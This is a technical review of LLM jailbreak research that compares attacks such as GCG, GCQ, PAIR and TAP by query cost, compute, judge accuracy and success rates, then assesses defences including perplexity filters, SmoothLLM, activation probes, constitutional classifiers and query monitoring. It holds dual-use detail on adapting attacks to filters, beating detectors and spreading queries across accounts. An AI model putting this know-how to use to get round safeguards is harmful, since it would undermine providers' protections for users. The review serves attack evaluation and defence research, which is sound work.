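Papers on jailbreaks usually report how many queries an attack uses, but what counts as a query varies widely. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) describes a public leaderboard that lists GCG at 256,000 queries. Each of those is a forward pass on a model the attacker runs and only has to score a short target string. A query in PAIR is a complete reply from the target, and it also requires one call to the attacker model and one to the judge. GCQ's queries return a score from a remote model, and a single score could take a dozen calls or more.

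### What the attacker pays for

Calls to the target are the only part of an attack that the target's provider can see, limit or charge for. Forward and backward passes on the attacker's own hardware take time and electricity. The attacker and judge models can run locally or through another paid API, so the same attack may look cheap or expensive depending on where they run.

Time and money can measure all of these, but the figures go out of date. In *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), one GCG test case against a seven-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. GCQ cost $80 for 574 strings, or 14 cents each, at early-2024 prices and excluding the hardware for the proxy.

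GCQ's loss took several calls to compute because OpenAI's API returned scores for only the five most likely tokens at each position, which often excluded the next token of the target string. Hayase and colleagues used a setting that raised a chosen token's score enough to put it in the top five, then corrected the reported probability for the change. The API accepted only one such adjustment per reply, and an adjustment that suits one token may not suit the next, so they scored the target one token at a time, adding each scored token to the prompt.

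For a prompt of p tokens and a target of t tokens, the calls process this many tokens in total:

pt + t(t + 1)/2

Scoring a 16-token target after a 20-token prompt takes 16 calls and 456 tokens. If the API returned the probability of every target token, one call and 36 tokens would be enough.

Counting requests can also understate the size of an attack. OpenAI's moderation service accepted 32 texts per request, so Hayase and colleagues scored 64,000 texts with the 2,000 requests they used to build a universal suffix against it.

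Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, count arithmetic operations instead, and include those of the attacker and judge models:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

The token count covers what the model reads and writes, and a backward pass counts as two forward passes. This lets us compare a token search with a conversation, but it leaves out anything the attacker prepared beforehand. Boreiko and colleagues point out that a stored list of working jailbreaks would count as no compute at all. The measure therefore understates the compute behind attacks that start from ready-made prompts, such as AutoDAN and the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Query counts also omit this preparation. The JailbreakBench leaderboard lists that random search at an average of 25 queries on one target, with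 suffixes that came from self-transfer, so the 25 queries can hardly include the search that found the starting suffix.

### A worked comparison

A GCG run on one request takes 256,000 local evaluations. A universal suffix built on 25 requests and two models takes up to 50 times as many, or 12.8 million, though the real number is lower because the search adds the requests one at a time. Zou and colleagues tried each suffix on 388 other requests. Divided among those, 12.8 million evaluations come to about 33,000 per request, plus one call to the target.

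GCQ takes roughly 20 steps per string. At each step, it evaluates 8,192 candidates locally, filters them to 32, and evaluates the loss of those 32 on the target. This adds up to about 164,000 local evaluations and 640 loss evaluations on the target per string. PAIR makes up to 90 calls to the target.

| Approach | Cost counted | 1 request | 50 requests | 388 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate GCG runs | Local evaluations | 256,000 | 12.8 million | 99.3 million |
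| Universal suffix | Local evaluations, at most | 12.8 million | 12.8 million | 12.8 million |
| Universal suffix | Target calls | 1 | 50 | 388 |
| GCQ | Local evaluations | 164,000 | 8.2 million | 63.6 million |
| GCQ | Loss evaluations on the target | 640 | 32,000 | 248,000 |
| PAIR | Target calls, at most | 90 | 4,500 | 34,900 |

At the same speed, finding the universal suffix would take as long as separate runs for 50 requests. At 20 minutes a run, that is about 17 hours on one processor, compared with 129 hours for 388 separate runs. The universal suffix would take somewhat longer in practice because one of its two source models has 13 billion parameters.

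PAIR needs far more calls to the target than the universal suffix but much less computation for a single request. The estimates below assume that each local evaluation processes 100 tokens, and that PAIR's attacker and judge each process 2,000 tokens per round on a 50-billion-parameter model. A GCG run on a seven-billion-parameter model takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, while a PAIR attack that uses all 90 rounds takes about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, excluding the target's replies. The universal suffix takes up to 2.6 × 10¹⁹, so an attacker would have to use it on about 700 requests to bring its computation per request down to PAIR's.

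These figures are per attempt. On GPT-4, the better of the two suffixes built on Vicuna worked on 34.5% of the 388 requests, or about 134. Identifying it took two searches and 776 calls, so each success required up to 191,000 local evaluations and about six calls. Trying all four suffixes raised the number of successes to about 182, but it required a third search on four models, which raised the total per success to as much as 281,000 evaluations. On Claude 2, the four suffixes together worked on about eight requests, so each success required up to 6.4 million evaluations.

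A universal suffix therefore takes the least effort for an attacker who has many requests and a target on which the suffix happens to work. PAIR takes less effort for a few requests to a model that returns only text. GCQ needs more calls than either, but it is the only one of the three that has made a remote model output exact strings. GCG is worth its computation when the attacker has the weights and less demanding methods fail, as PAIR nearly always does on Llama-2.

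### Who decides that an attack worked

Suppose a model trained to refuse poetry replies "Here is a poem about the sea" and then writes a few disconnected phrases. The simplest judge searches the reply for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". It finds none here and records a success. Mazeika and colleagues count a reply if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, even if it made mistakes, but exclude vague or very short attempts. They want to measure the model's willingness separately from its ability. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measure both:

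score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. If the judge rates the poem 0.25 for being specific and 0 for being convincing, the poem scores 0.125.

Two studies compared automated judges' verdicts with human labels. JailbreakBench used 300 replies and the majority vote of three experts, who agreed with one another about 95% of the time. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies themselves, without knowing which attack or model had produced each one. The table shows how often each judge flagged a reply that people considered harmless and how often it missed a real jailbreak.

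| Judge | JailbreakBench: wrongly flagged | JailbreakBench: missed | Boreiko and colleagues: wrongly flagged | Boreiko and colleagues: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | | |
| GPT-4 | 10.0% | 9.1% | | |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama Guard | 9.0% | 60.9% | 8% | 52% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 13.2% | 10.9% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama-3-70B with JailbreakBench's prompt | 11.6% | 5.5% | 3% | 42% |

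The 64.2% false-positive rate for the refusal-phrase judge partly reflects the test set. JailbreakBench's set includes 100 harmless questions, which a model normally answers without refusing, so by design this judge counts most of those answers as jailbreaks. The published rates imply about 190 harmless replies. If the judge counted all 100 answers to harmless questions as jailbreaks, it wrongly flagged about 24% of the other harmless replies. Even a 24% false-positive rate would make an attack that truly succeeds on 10% of requests appear to succeed on about 31%, and a 64.2% rate would raise that to about 67%.

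A judge's accuracy also depends on the replies it grades. Llama-3-70B with the same prompt missed 5.5% of jailbreaks in one study and 42% in the other. Boreiko and colleagues think the model often lacks information about which topics count as harmful. When they listed the topics in the prompt, it missed 6%, though it wrongly flagged 10%. The HarmBench classifier matched human judgments on 93% of its developers' examples, 92% of Boreiko and colleagues', and 78% of JailbreakBench's.

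Mazeika and colleagues also tested the judges on replies designed to mislead them. Refusal-phrase matching correctly classified only 45% of replies that opened with a refusal and then complied. It also counted about 72% of harmless paragraphs unrelated to the request as successful jailbreaks, while a GPT-4 judge rejected all of them.

Souly and colleagues measured how far the judges inflate scores. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal-phrase matching scored replies an average of 0.48 above the labellers' median rating, and the GPT-4 prompt from the PAIR paper scored them 0.15 above it. The HarmBench classifier and the researchers' own rubric were each about 0.01 too high.

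Refusal-phrase matching also tended to give higher scores to the jailbreaks that people rated worse. The rank correlation between its scores and people's was −0.39, compared with 0.82 for the HarmBench classifier and 0.85 for the rubric. Souly and colleagues attribute this to their finding that jailbreaks which get past refusal training tend to make the model less capable. For example, an earlier paper reported 43% success on GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their jailbreaks came mainly from social media and papers on hand-written or translated prompts, so the inflation could be larger or smaller for optimised suffixes.

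If the judge that guides a PAIR or TAP search also measures its success, every reply the judge wrongly labels a jailbreak counts as one. HarmBench therefore provides a separate classifier for use during attacks. On the human-labelled examples, this classifier made 51 errors and the official one, which scores the final results, made 41, with 26 in common. This suggests that the official classifier should reject about half of the replies that the attack classifier wrongly accepts.

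The choice of test requests can also inflate success rates. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions ask how to make a bomb. Mazeika and colleagues removed near-duplicates and were left with 58 distinct behaviours. Some of the "new" requests that Zou and colleagues used to test their universal suffixes must therefore closely resemble the 25 they used to build them, which makes the results weaker evidence that the suffixes generalise.

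### How many tries count as one

Suppose researchers try ten prompts on each of 100 requests and get 50 successes. The average success rate, the measure HarmBench reports, is 5%. The share of requests with at least one success could be anywhere from 5%, if the same five requests succeeded every time, to 50%, if every success came from a different request. The average suits an attacker who makes one attempt with a prompt chosen in advance, while the share with at least one success suits an attacker who can keep trying and recognise a success.

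Sampling temperature changes the result in a similar way. Software divides the model's raw token scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely token and a high one spreads probability more evenly across tokens. Suppose that at temperature 1, a model's first token begins a refusal with probability 0.95 and a compliant answer with probability 0.05.

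| Temperature | Chance of a compliant opening | Chance of at least one in ten replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 87% |

Mazeika and colleagues used greedy decoding (temperature 0). Boreiko and colleagues also used it for random search, so that the attack couldn't succeed through a lucky sample. Greedy decoding makes results repeatable but understates the risk from an attacker who can retry the same prompt.

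Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the number of tokens the target generates could change the success rate by up to 30% when success was measured by refusal-phrase matching. A longer reply has more room for a refusal phrase. They fixed the length at 512 tokens.

### The same targets and the same judge

HarmBench compares 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. The next table shows success rates in per cent on its text requests, some of which ask for copyrighted text or refer to a supplied document. The replayed suffixes came from a search on two Llama-2 and two Vicuna models. "TAP from GPT-4" means prompts that TAP developed with GPT-4 as both target and judge.

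| Model | No attack | GCG | Replayed GCG suffix | PAIR | TAP | TAP from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.8 | 32.5 | source | 9.3 | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 19.8 | 67.0 | source | 47.5 | 54.8 | 62.1 |
| R2D2 | 14.2 | 5.5 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 60.8 | 54.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 21.3 | | 38.9 | 46.8 | 47.7 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | about 21 | | 22.0 | 39.3 | 43.0 | 54.8 |
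| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | about 9 | | 22.3 | 33.0 | 36.4 | 58.5 |
| Gemini Pro | about 18 | | 18.0 | 35.1 | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | about 2 | | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, replayed suffixes succeeded on 22.0% of requests, but the first column shows that the model complied with about 21% without an attack, so the suffixes added almost nothing. They added nothing on Gemini Pro. Combining different types of request hides part of the effect, however. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the replayed suffixes raised success from 21.3% to 38.9% overall, and from 16.5% to 45.6% on the standard requests alone.

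HarmBench reports average success rates of 54.3% for GCG, 45.2% for TAP and 40.7% for PAIR. But GCG can't run on closed models, so its average leaves out the Claude models, which lower the averages for TAP and PAIR. On the 19 models where all three attacks ran, GCG averaged 54.3%, TAP 51.2% and PAIR 45.7%. The ranking also changes from model to model. GCG's success rate was more than three times that of PAIR or TAP on Llama-2-7B, but far lower than theirs on R2D2, a model trained against GCG.

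PAIR and TAP may have been at a disadvantage because Mazeika and colleagues replaced the closed models in these attacks with Mixtral 8x7B to save money. On GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 36.4% of requests with Mixtral as its judge, while prompts it had developed with GPT-4 as both target and judge succeeded on 58.5%. The better judge probably explains much of the gap, but it could also have helped that GPT-4 Turbo is closely related to GPT-4.

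Model size made no consistent difference to GCG's success rate. The attack succeeded on 32.5% of requests against the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, 30.0% against the one with 13 billion and 37.5% against the one with 70 billion.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models. They used 300 HarmBench requests, put Llama-2's safety instructions before every conversation, and judged the responses with the HarmBench classifier. They also repeated each attack with a limit on how unnatural the prompt could be. To set the limit, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text, and used the counts to estimate the probability of each token given the one before. A prompt exceeds the limit if any eight consecutive tokens have a perplexity above 38,276 by this measure, and 99.9% of ordinary text stays within it.

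Applying the limit to unadapted attacks reduced the success of GCG and random search to almost nothing but barely affected PAIR. Boreiko and colleagues then adapted every attack to the limit. GCG shortlisted only tokens that kept the prompt within the limit, random search accepted a change only if the prompt stayed within it, and PAIR discarded prompts that exceeded it and wrote new ones. The table shows success rates in per cent without the limit and, after adaptation, with it.

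| Model | GCG | Random search with written prompt | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36, 24 | 82, 63 | 1, 0 | 3, 5 | 4, 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10, 7 | 97, 96 | 2, 2 | 5, 6 | 4, 3 |
| Gemma-7B | 14, 14 | 46, 45 | 15, 15 | 0, 1 | 9, 8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 70, 60 | 98, 95 | 67, 55 | 32, 32 | 19, 17 |
| Average of ten models | 28, 24 | 89, 82 | 22, 19 | 10, 10 | 13, 13 |

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that token searches beat attacks designed to produce readable text, even when all of them must produce fairly natural text. The table supports this for these settings, but random search also used a hand-written prompt, so its lead over GCG doesn't reflect the search method alone. The judge also checked up to ten prompts from different points in each random search, giving each search several chances to succeed.

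The attacks didn't have equal compute either, because each kept its own stopping rule, but Boreiko and colleagues report how many operations each one used. On 50 requests to Llama-2-7B, random search succeeded 62% of the time under the token-pair limit, with a median of 5.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. When the limit used Llama-2's own perplexity instead, the success rate was again 62%, but the median rose to 2.3 × 10¹⁷. Stopping every attack at 10¹⁷ operations would have made the second limit look like a much better defence, although it mainly made the attack slower.

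The two strongest attacks give different rankings of model safety. GCG succeeded less often on Llama-3.1-8B than on the older Llama-2-7B, while random search succeeded more often. Gemma-7B resisted random search best. It often produced the target token quickly and then refused immediately, but only when the safety instructions were present.

Differences between studies can be larger than differences between attacks. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B was 94% in Mehrotra and colleagues' test, 88% in the original PAIR paper, 47.5% in HarmBench and 19% in Boreiko and colleagues' test. A lenient judge can't explain the drop from 88%, because that figure came from Llama Guard, which misses about half of real jailbreaks. HarmBench included requests that are harder to satisfy, such as those for copyrighted text, but PAIR reached only 59% even on its standard requests. HarmBench and Boreiko and colleagues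 used the same classifier and attacker model, and the most obvious difference between their tests is the safety instructions. These hardly affected GCG's success rate, which was 67% and 70% in the two tests.

The newest models in these two comparisons date from 2024. *Claudini* and Hagendorff et al. tested newer models in 2026, but each used its own task and measure of success, so their results can't be added to these tables.

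### The methods side by side

In the last two columns of the table below, the Llama-2-7B results come only from Boreiko and colleagues, without the naturalness limit, and the GPT-4 Turbo results come only from HarmBench. A blank means the study didn't run the attack on that model, so any figure from another study would come from a different judge or set of requests. HarmBench built its replayed suffixes on four models, which takes more local compute than the two-model search in the table.

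| Method | Access to the target | Target queries per request | Local compute per request | Exact strings | Llama-2-7B | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Weights | None | 256,000 evaluations, 500 backward passes | 88% on Vicuna-7B, 57% on Llama-2-7B | 36% | |
| GCG suffix, replayed | Text only | 1 | Up to 33,000 evaluations, over 388 requests | None in the pairings tested | | 22% |
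| GCQ | Scores | About 640 loss evaluations, often several calls each | About 164,000 evaluations on a proxy | 86% on GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | | |
| PAL | Scores | Up to 25,000 | A full search on the proxy, then 128 candidates per step | Not tested | | |
| Random search with written prompt | Scores | Up to 100,000 | None | Not tested | 82% | |
| PAIR | Text only | Up to 60 or 90 | One attacker call and one judge call per query | Not tested | 4% | 33% |
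| TAP | Text only | Up to 340 | Attacker and evaluator calls | Not tested | | 36% |
| Best-of-N | Text only | Up to 10,000 | Judge calls | Not tested | | |

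## How defences change the comparison

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks on models whose only protection was refusal training. A company that runs a model can also filter prompts, alter them before the model reads them, monitor the model's activations and replies, and limit what each user sends. These measures don't affect all attacks equally, so adding one can change which attack works best.

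### Filtering improbable text

GCG's suffixes have high perplexity, so a simple perplexity filter can reject them. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested such a filter on universal suffixes built on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B. The threshold was the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. The filter blocked every prompt with a suffix on four of five open models and let about 1% through on the fifth.

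A second version of the filter, which checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens, caught every suffix. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.1 each and 20 suffix tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only 40, because the ordinary text dilutes the suffix, but a window inside the suffix has a perplexity of 10,000.

The filters also rejected harmless prompts. On ordinary instructions from a standard benchmark, the whole-prompt filter rejected 6.3% and the windowed filter 8.9%. If 100 of a service's million daily requests are attacks, a 6.3% false-alarm rate means rejecting about 63,000 harmless requests to stop those 100. Jain and colleagues considered this many false alarms unacceptable and suggested passing suspicious prompts to another defence instead of rejecting them.

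*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on newer models with 48 JailbreakBench requests. One was a perplexity filter with its threshold at the 90th percentile of harmless chat prompts, so about 10% of such prompts exceed it. The other was a small version of Llama Guard that classified the prompt. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, measured with the HarmBench classifier.

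| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B: no filter | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard | Mistral-7B: no filter | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 68.8 | 0 | 0 | 77.1 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 25.0 | 25.0 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 6.3 |
| TAP | 33.3 | 33.3 | 4.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| AutoDAN | 91.7 | 91.7 | 0 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 2.1 |

Without a filter, GCG did much better than PAIR and TAP. With the perplexity filter, PAIR and TAP did better because they produce fluent text. Llama Guard stopped nearly all the attacks, probably because it checks for harmful meaning. GCG leaves the harmful request in plain words next to the suffix, and even a rewritten request usually has to make clear what is wanted.

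None of the attacks in the table accounted for the filters. Turbal and colleagues' own attack did, and with Llama Guard in place it succeeded on 85% of requests to Qwen and 98% of those to Mistral.

Jain and colleagues had also tried adapting GCG to their filter, by adding perplexity to the loss:

L = (1 − α) L_target + α L_perplexity

With α at 0.1, the prompts nearly always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Larger values of α made the attack ineffective. Cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised the attack's success rate from 32% to 52%, and 32% of these shorter attacks passed the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues concluded that it was difficult, with the search methods of 2023, to find suffixes that both jailbroke the model and passed the filter.

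GCG remained nearly as successful when Boreiko and colleagues later adapted it to their naturalness limit, but that limit rejects far less ordinary text than Jain and colleagues' filters did. A provider can tighten the threshold to make an adapted token search harder, though this also rejects more ordinary prompts.

### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

A provider can also try to break a suffix without detecting it. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt. The paraphrase usually dropped the suffix's odd tokens and kept the request. The attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, close to the rates for the same requests with no suffix. Paraphrasing also lowered the models' scores on ordinary instructions by roughly 10 to 15%.

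Randomly splitting tokens into smaller pieces worked less well, reducing attack success on Vicuna only to 52%. It also made Vicuna comply more often with harmful requests that had no suffix (11% instead of 6%), so refusal training evidently depends in part on the usual way of splitting text.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fragility of optimised suffixes. It makes N copies of the prompt, changes a small percentage of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on all of them. It returns one of the jailbroken replies if they make up more than half of the total, and one of the harmless replies otherwise.

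If each altered copy has an independent probability α of defeating the attack, the probability that the vote goes the right way is:

P(defence works) = Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence works 99.4% of the time. With α = 0.3, it works only 15% of the time, so voting strengthens the defence against fragile prompts and weakens it against robust ones. Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee from this formula, but it assumes that a suffix always fails once a fixed number of its characters have changed, which is only approximately true of real suffixes.

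In tests, replacing random characters in more than six copies of the prompt cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama-2. Using only two copies, with 10% of characters replaced, reduced it to 13.9% and 3.1%, respectively. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 only halved, presumably because a persuasive paragraph still makes sense with a few typos.

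Running ten copies takes ten times the computation, and the changed characters also affect honest users. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) warns that character changes can make ordinary requests unintelligible, and proposes changes that preserve meaning instead. But *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that most such alternatives need a second language model, which adds computation and may itself need defending.

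Robey and colleagues also describe a version that answers the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. They report that it preserved usefulness and was about as robust. As described, however, it would fully answer a prompt with a fragile suffix, because such a suffix fails on most altered copies. Anyone deploying this version should first check the step that decides whether to answer the original prompt.

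### Attacks tailored to the defence

A replayed suffix comes from a search that did not account for the defence, so it gets past the defence only by chance. If a defence stops 99% of the suffixes that would otherwise work, a single replayed suffix has a 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who tests 512 such suffixes on the defended system can expect about five to get through, and can start the next step from the best of them. Close variants often pass or fail together, so the real number could be far from five, but the search can still move towards prompts that the defence accepts.

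A query-based attacker doesn't need to know how a defence works, because the search measures the output of the whole system, including any filter. The search does need usable feedback, though, and identical refusals don't provide it.

Researchers now expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because an old attack run unchanged shows only whether the defence stops attackers who haven't heard of it. Robey and colleagues ran a partly adaptive test of SmoothLLM. GCG needs a gradient and SmoothLLM's vote has none, so they ran GCG on a similar system that does have one and then tried the resulting suffixes on SmoothLLM. These suffixes did no better than ordinary ones, but this was still a transfer attack, and a search that queried SmoothLLM itself might have done better.

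Jain and colleagues argue that resisting an attacker with full knowledge is too strict a standard for many systems. Companies keep their filters' parameters secret, and an attacker who had the model's weights could remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Secrecy makes an attack harder, but it protects less against an attacker who can send queries to learn what the filter accepts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concludes that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are attacks hidden in material the model processes.

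*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding test of trained models. It runs GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR afresh on every defended model instead of replaying old prompts. It also removes known refusal directions from the models' activations, and measures the models' general ability and how often they refuse harmless requests.

If an adaptive attack always succeeds eventually, the effort it takes is more informative than its success rate. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that every frontier model was still vulnerable, but that the time to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months for some models.

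### Training against attacks and reading activations

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data, paired with the refusals the model should give. This is quick for image classifiers, where a few gradient steps produce an attack, but generating a GCG prompt takes far longer. At the 20 minutes per prompt reported in HarmBench, generating 10,000 would occupy one processor for 139 days, and the model would change in the meantime.

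Jain and colleagues trained a model on data in which about 20% of the examples were attack prompts written by people. In their best case, compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%, but the success rate with a GCG suffix fell only from 96% to 95%. When they also trained the model away from specific harmful replies, it began repeating single words and became unusable.

R2D2, a model trained against GCG, resisted that attack in HarmBench but not PAIR or TAP. Training on optimised suffixes evidently gave little protection against the readable prompts that PAIR and TAP produce.

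Representation-level defences check the model's activations for signs of an attack. One of these, JBShield, measures one signal for harmful content and another for a jailbreak, each at a single layer, and flags a prompt only if both are high. Its developers reported a 0% attack success rate in some settings. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that an attack tailored to the defence succeeded 46.2% of the time on average on Llama-3-8B. Requiring both signals reduces false alarms, but an attacker only has to suppress one of them to avoid detection.

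*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) finds the same weakness in other detectors that rely on one layer or one fixed refusal direction. The most informative layer varies between models, and even between prompts to the same model, so an attack can shift the warning signs to a layer that the detector doesn't check.

Derya and Sunar's replacement measures how strongly the activations point along the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. It flags combinations that are unusual for both harmless and plainly harmful prompts. Suppose harmless prompts score about 0.1 at two layers and harmful ones about 0.6 at both. A prompt that scores 0.6 at one and 0.1 at the other has two normal values, but the combination is suspicious. The distance takes these correlations into account:

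d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the prompt's list of 15 numbers, μ is the average list for a reference group, and Σ describes how the numbers usually vary together.

They then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation. It had to suppress refusal while keeping the pattern across layers normal, and those goals conflict. This is a much better test than JBShield's original one, but another team might find a stronger attack. Derya and Sunar cite such a case, in which Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation of Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains a model to interrupt harmful internal states, and reached 100% success.

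### A system tested on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's separate classifiers for prompts and replies, and lists GCG among the attacks that the reply classifier mitigates. Even if a suffix makes the model answer, the reply classifier can still recognise the answer as harmful. The first version of the system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of live traffic.

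Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation this takes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, scores the conversation as the model writes. Because the model has already computed those activations, the probe takes thousands of times less computation than even a small separate classifier. Averaging the score over recent tokens prevents one odd token from causing a flag. When the probe flags an exchange, a classifier based on a smaller Claude model also scores it, and the system combines the two scores.

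In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the false-alarm rate could be lower. The extra computation was 3.5% of what the previous generation of classifiers needed.

Human testers then spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could keep adjusting their prompts based on the defended system's replies. They found one serious jailbreak, after 30 hours, but none that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions.

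The previous generation had 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The new system therefore looks more robust, but there are too few jailbreaks to estimate by how much. For an intermediate version of the system, the paid testing programme also found no jailbreak that worked on all the questions, but outside experts later found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

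These classifiers cover only those weapons topics, and the tests didn't measure a success rate for GCG or PAIR, so the results can't be compared directly with the earlier tables.

### Monitoring a series of queries

A query-based attack also leaves evidence in the prompts that failed. The table shows how this evidence differs between attacks.

| Attack | A single prompt | The series of queries |
|---|---|---|
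| Replayed GCG suffix | A plain request followed by improbable tokens | As little as one query |
| GCQ | Mostly improbable tokens | Hundreds of scored prompts, many of them nearly identical |
| PAIR or TAP | Fluent text that reframes the request | Up to 90 or 340 different wordings of the same request |
| Best-of-N | The request with altered characters | Up to 10,000 variations of the same request |

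Withholding token scores stops GCQ, PAL and score-based random search but has no effect on PAIR, TAP or Best-of-N. It also takes the scores away from developers who use them for other purposes.

Rate limits mainly slow attacks that need many queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, PAL's average of 10,700 queries for a success on Llama-2 would take 11 days, while all 90 of PAIR's queries could run in a few minutes. An attacker with 11 accounts could finish the PAL search in a day, so the provider would also need to compare prompts across accounts. A lower limit would slow more attacks but also inconvenience customers who send many legitimate requests.

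Two prompts from a token search may share 19 of their 20 suffix tokens, which a simple text comparison would detect. Two PAIR prompts may share few words, so the provider would have to compare their meaning. In either case, similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack, because an ordinary program that fills in a template can also send thousands of nearly identical prompts.

Counting a user's flagged prompts can work better than judging each prompt separately. With a perplexity filter that wrongly flags 6.3% of ordinary prompts, a typical user would trigger about six flags in 100 prompts, while a token search not adapted to the filter would trigger nearly 100. A filter too inaccurate to block single prompts might still identify suspicious accounts. Those accounts would need a further check, since someone who regularly sends code or unusual text could also trigger many flags. *Boundary Point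 Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, 2026) also recommends monitoring batches of queries, because an automated attack that was hard to stop in a single exchange still triggered many flags during its search.

This does little against a replayed suffix. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes a check for such reusable attacks. When a moderation tool flags a reply, the system separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it on ten other harmful requests. A universal suffix should work on several of them, but a suffix that works on only one request could escape detection. Checking every prompt this way would take too much compute, so the system checks only flagged replies and also misses any attack whose reply the moderation tool fails to flag.

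All of this monitoring requires a provider between the attacker and the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run GCG for as long as they like without sending queries to anyone, and can leave out any separate filter. In the 2025 talk, Davies said open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.
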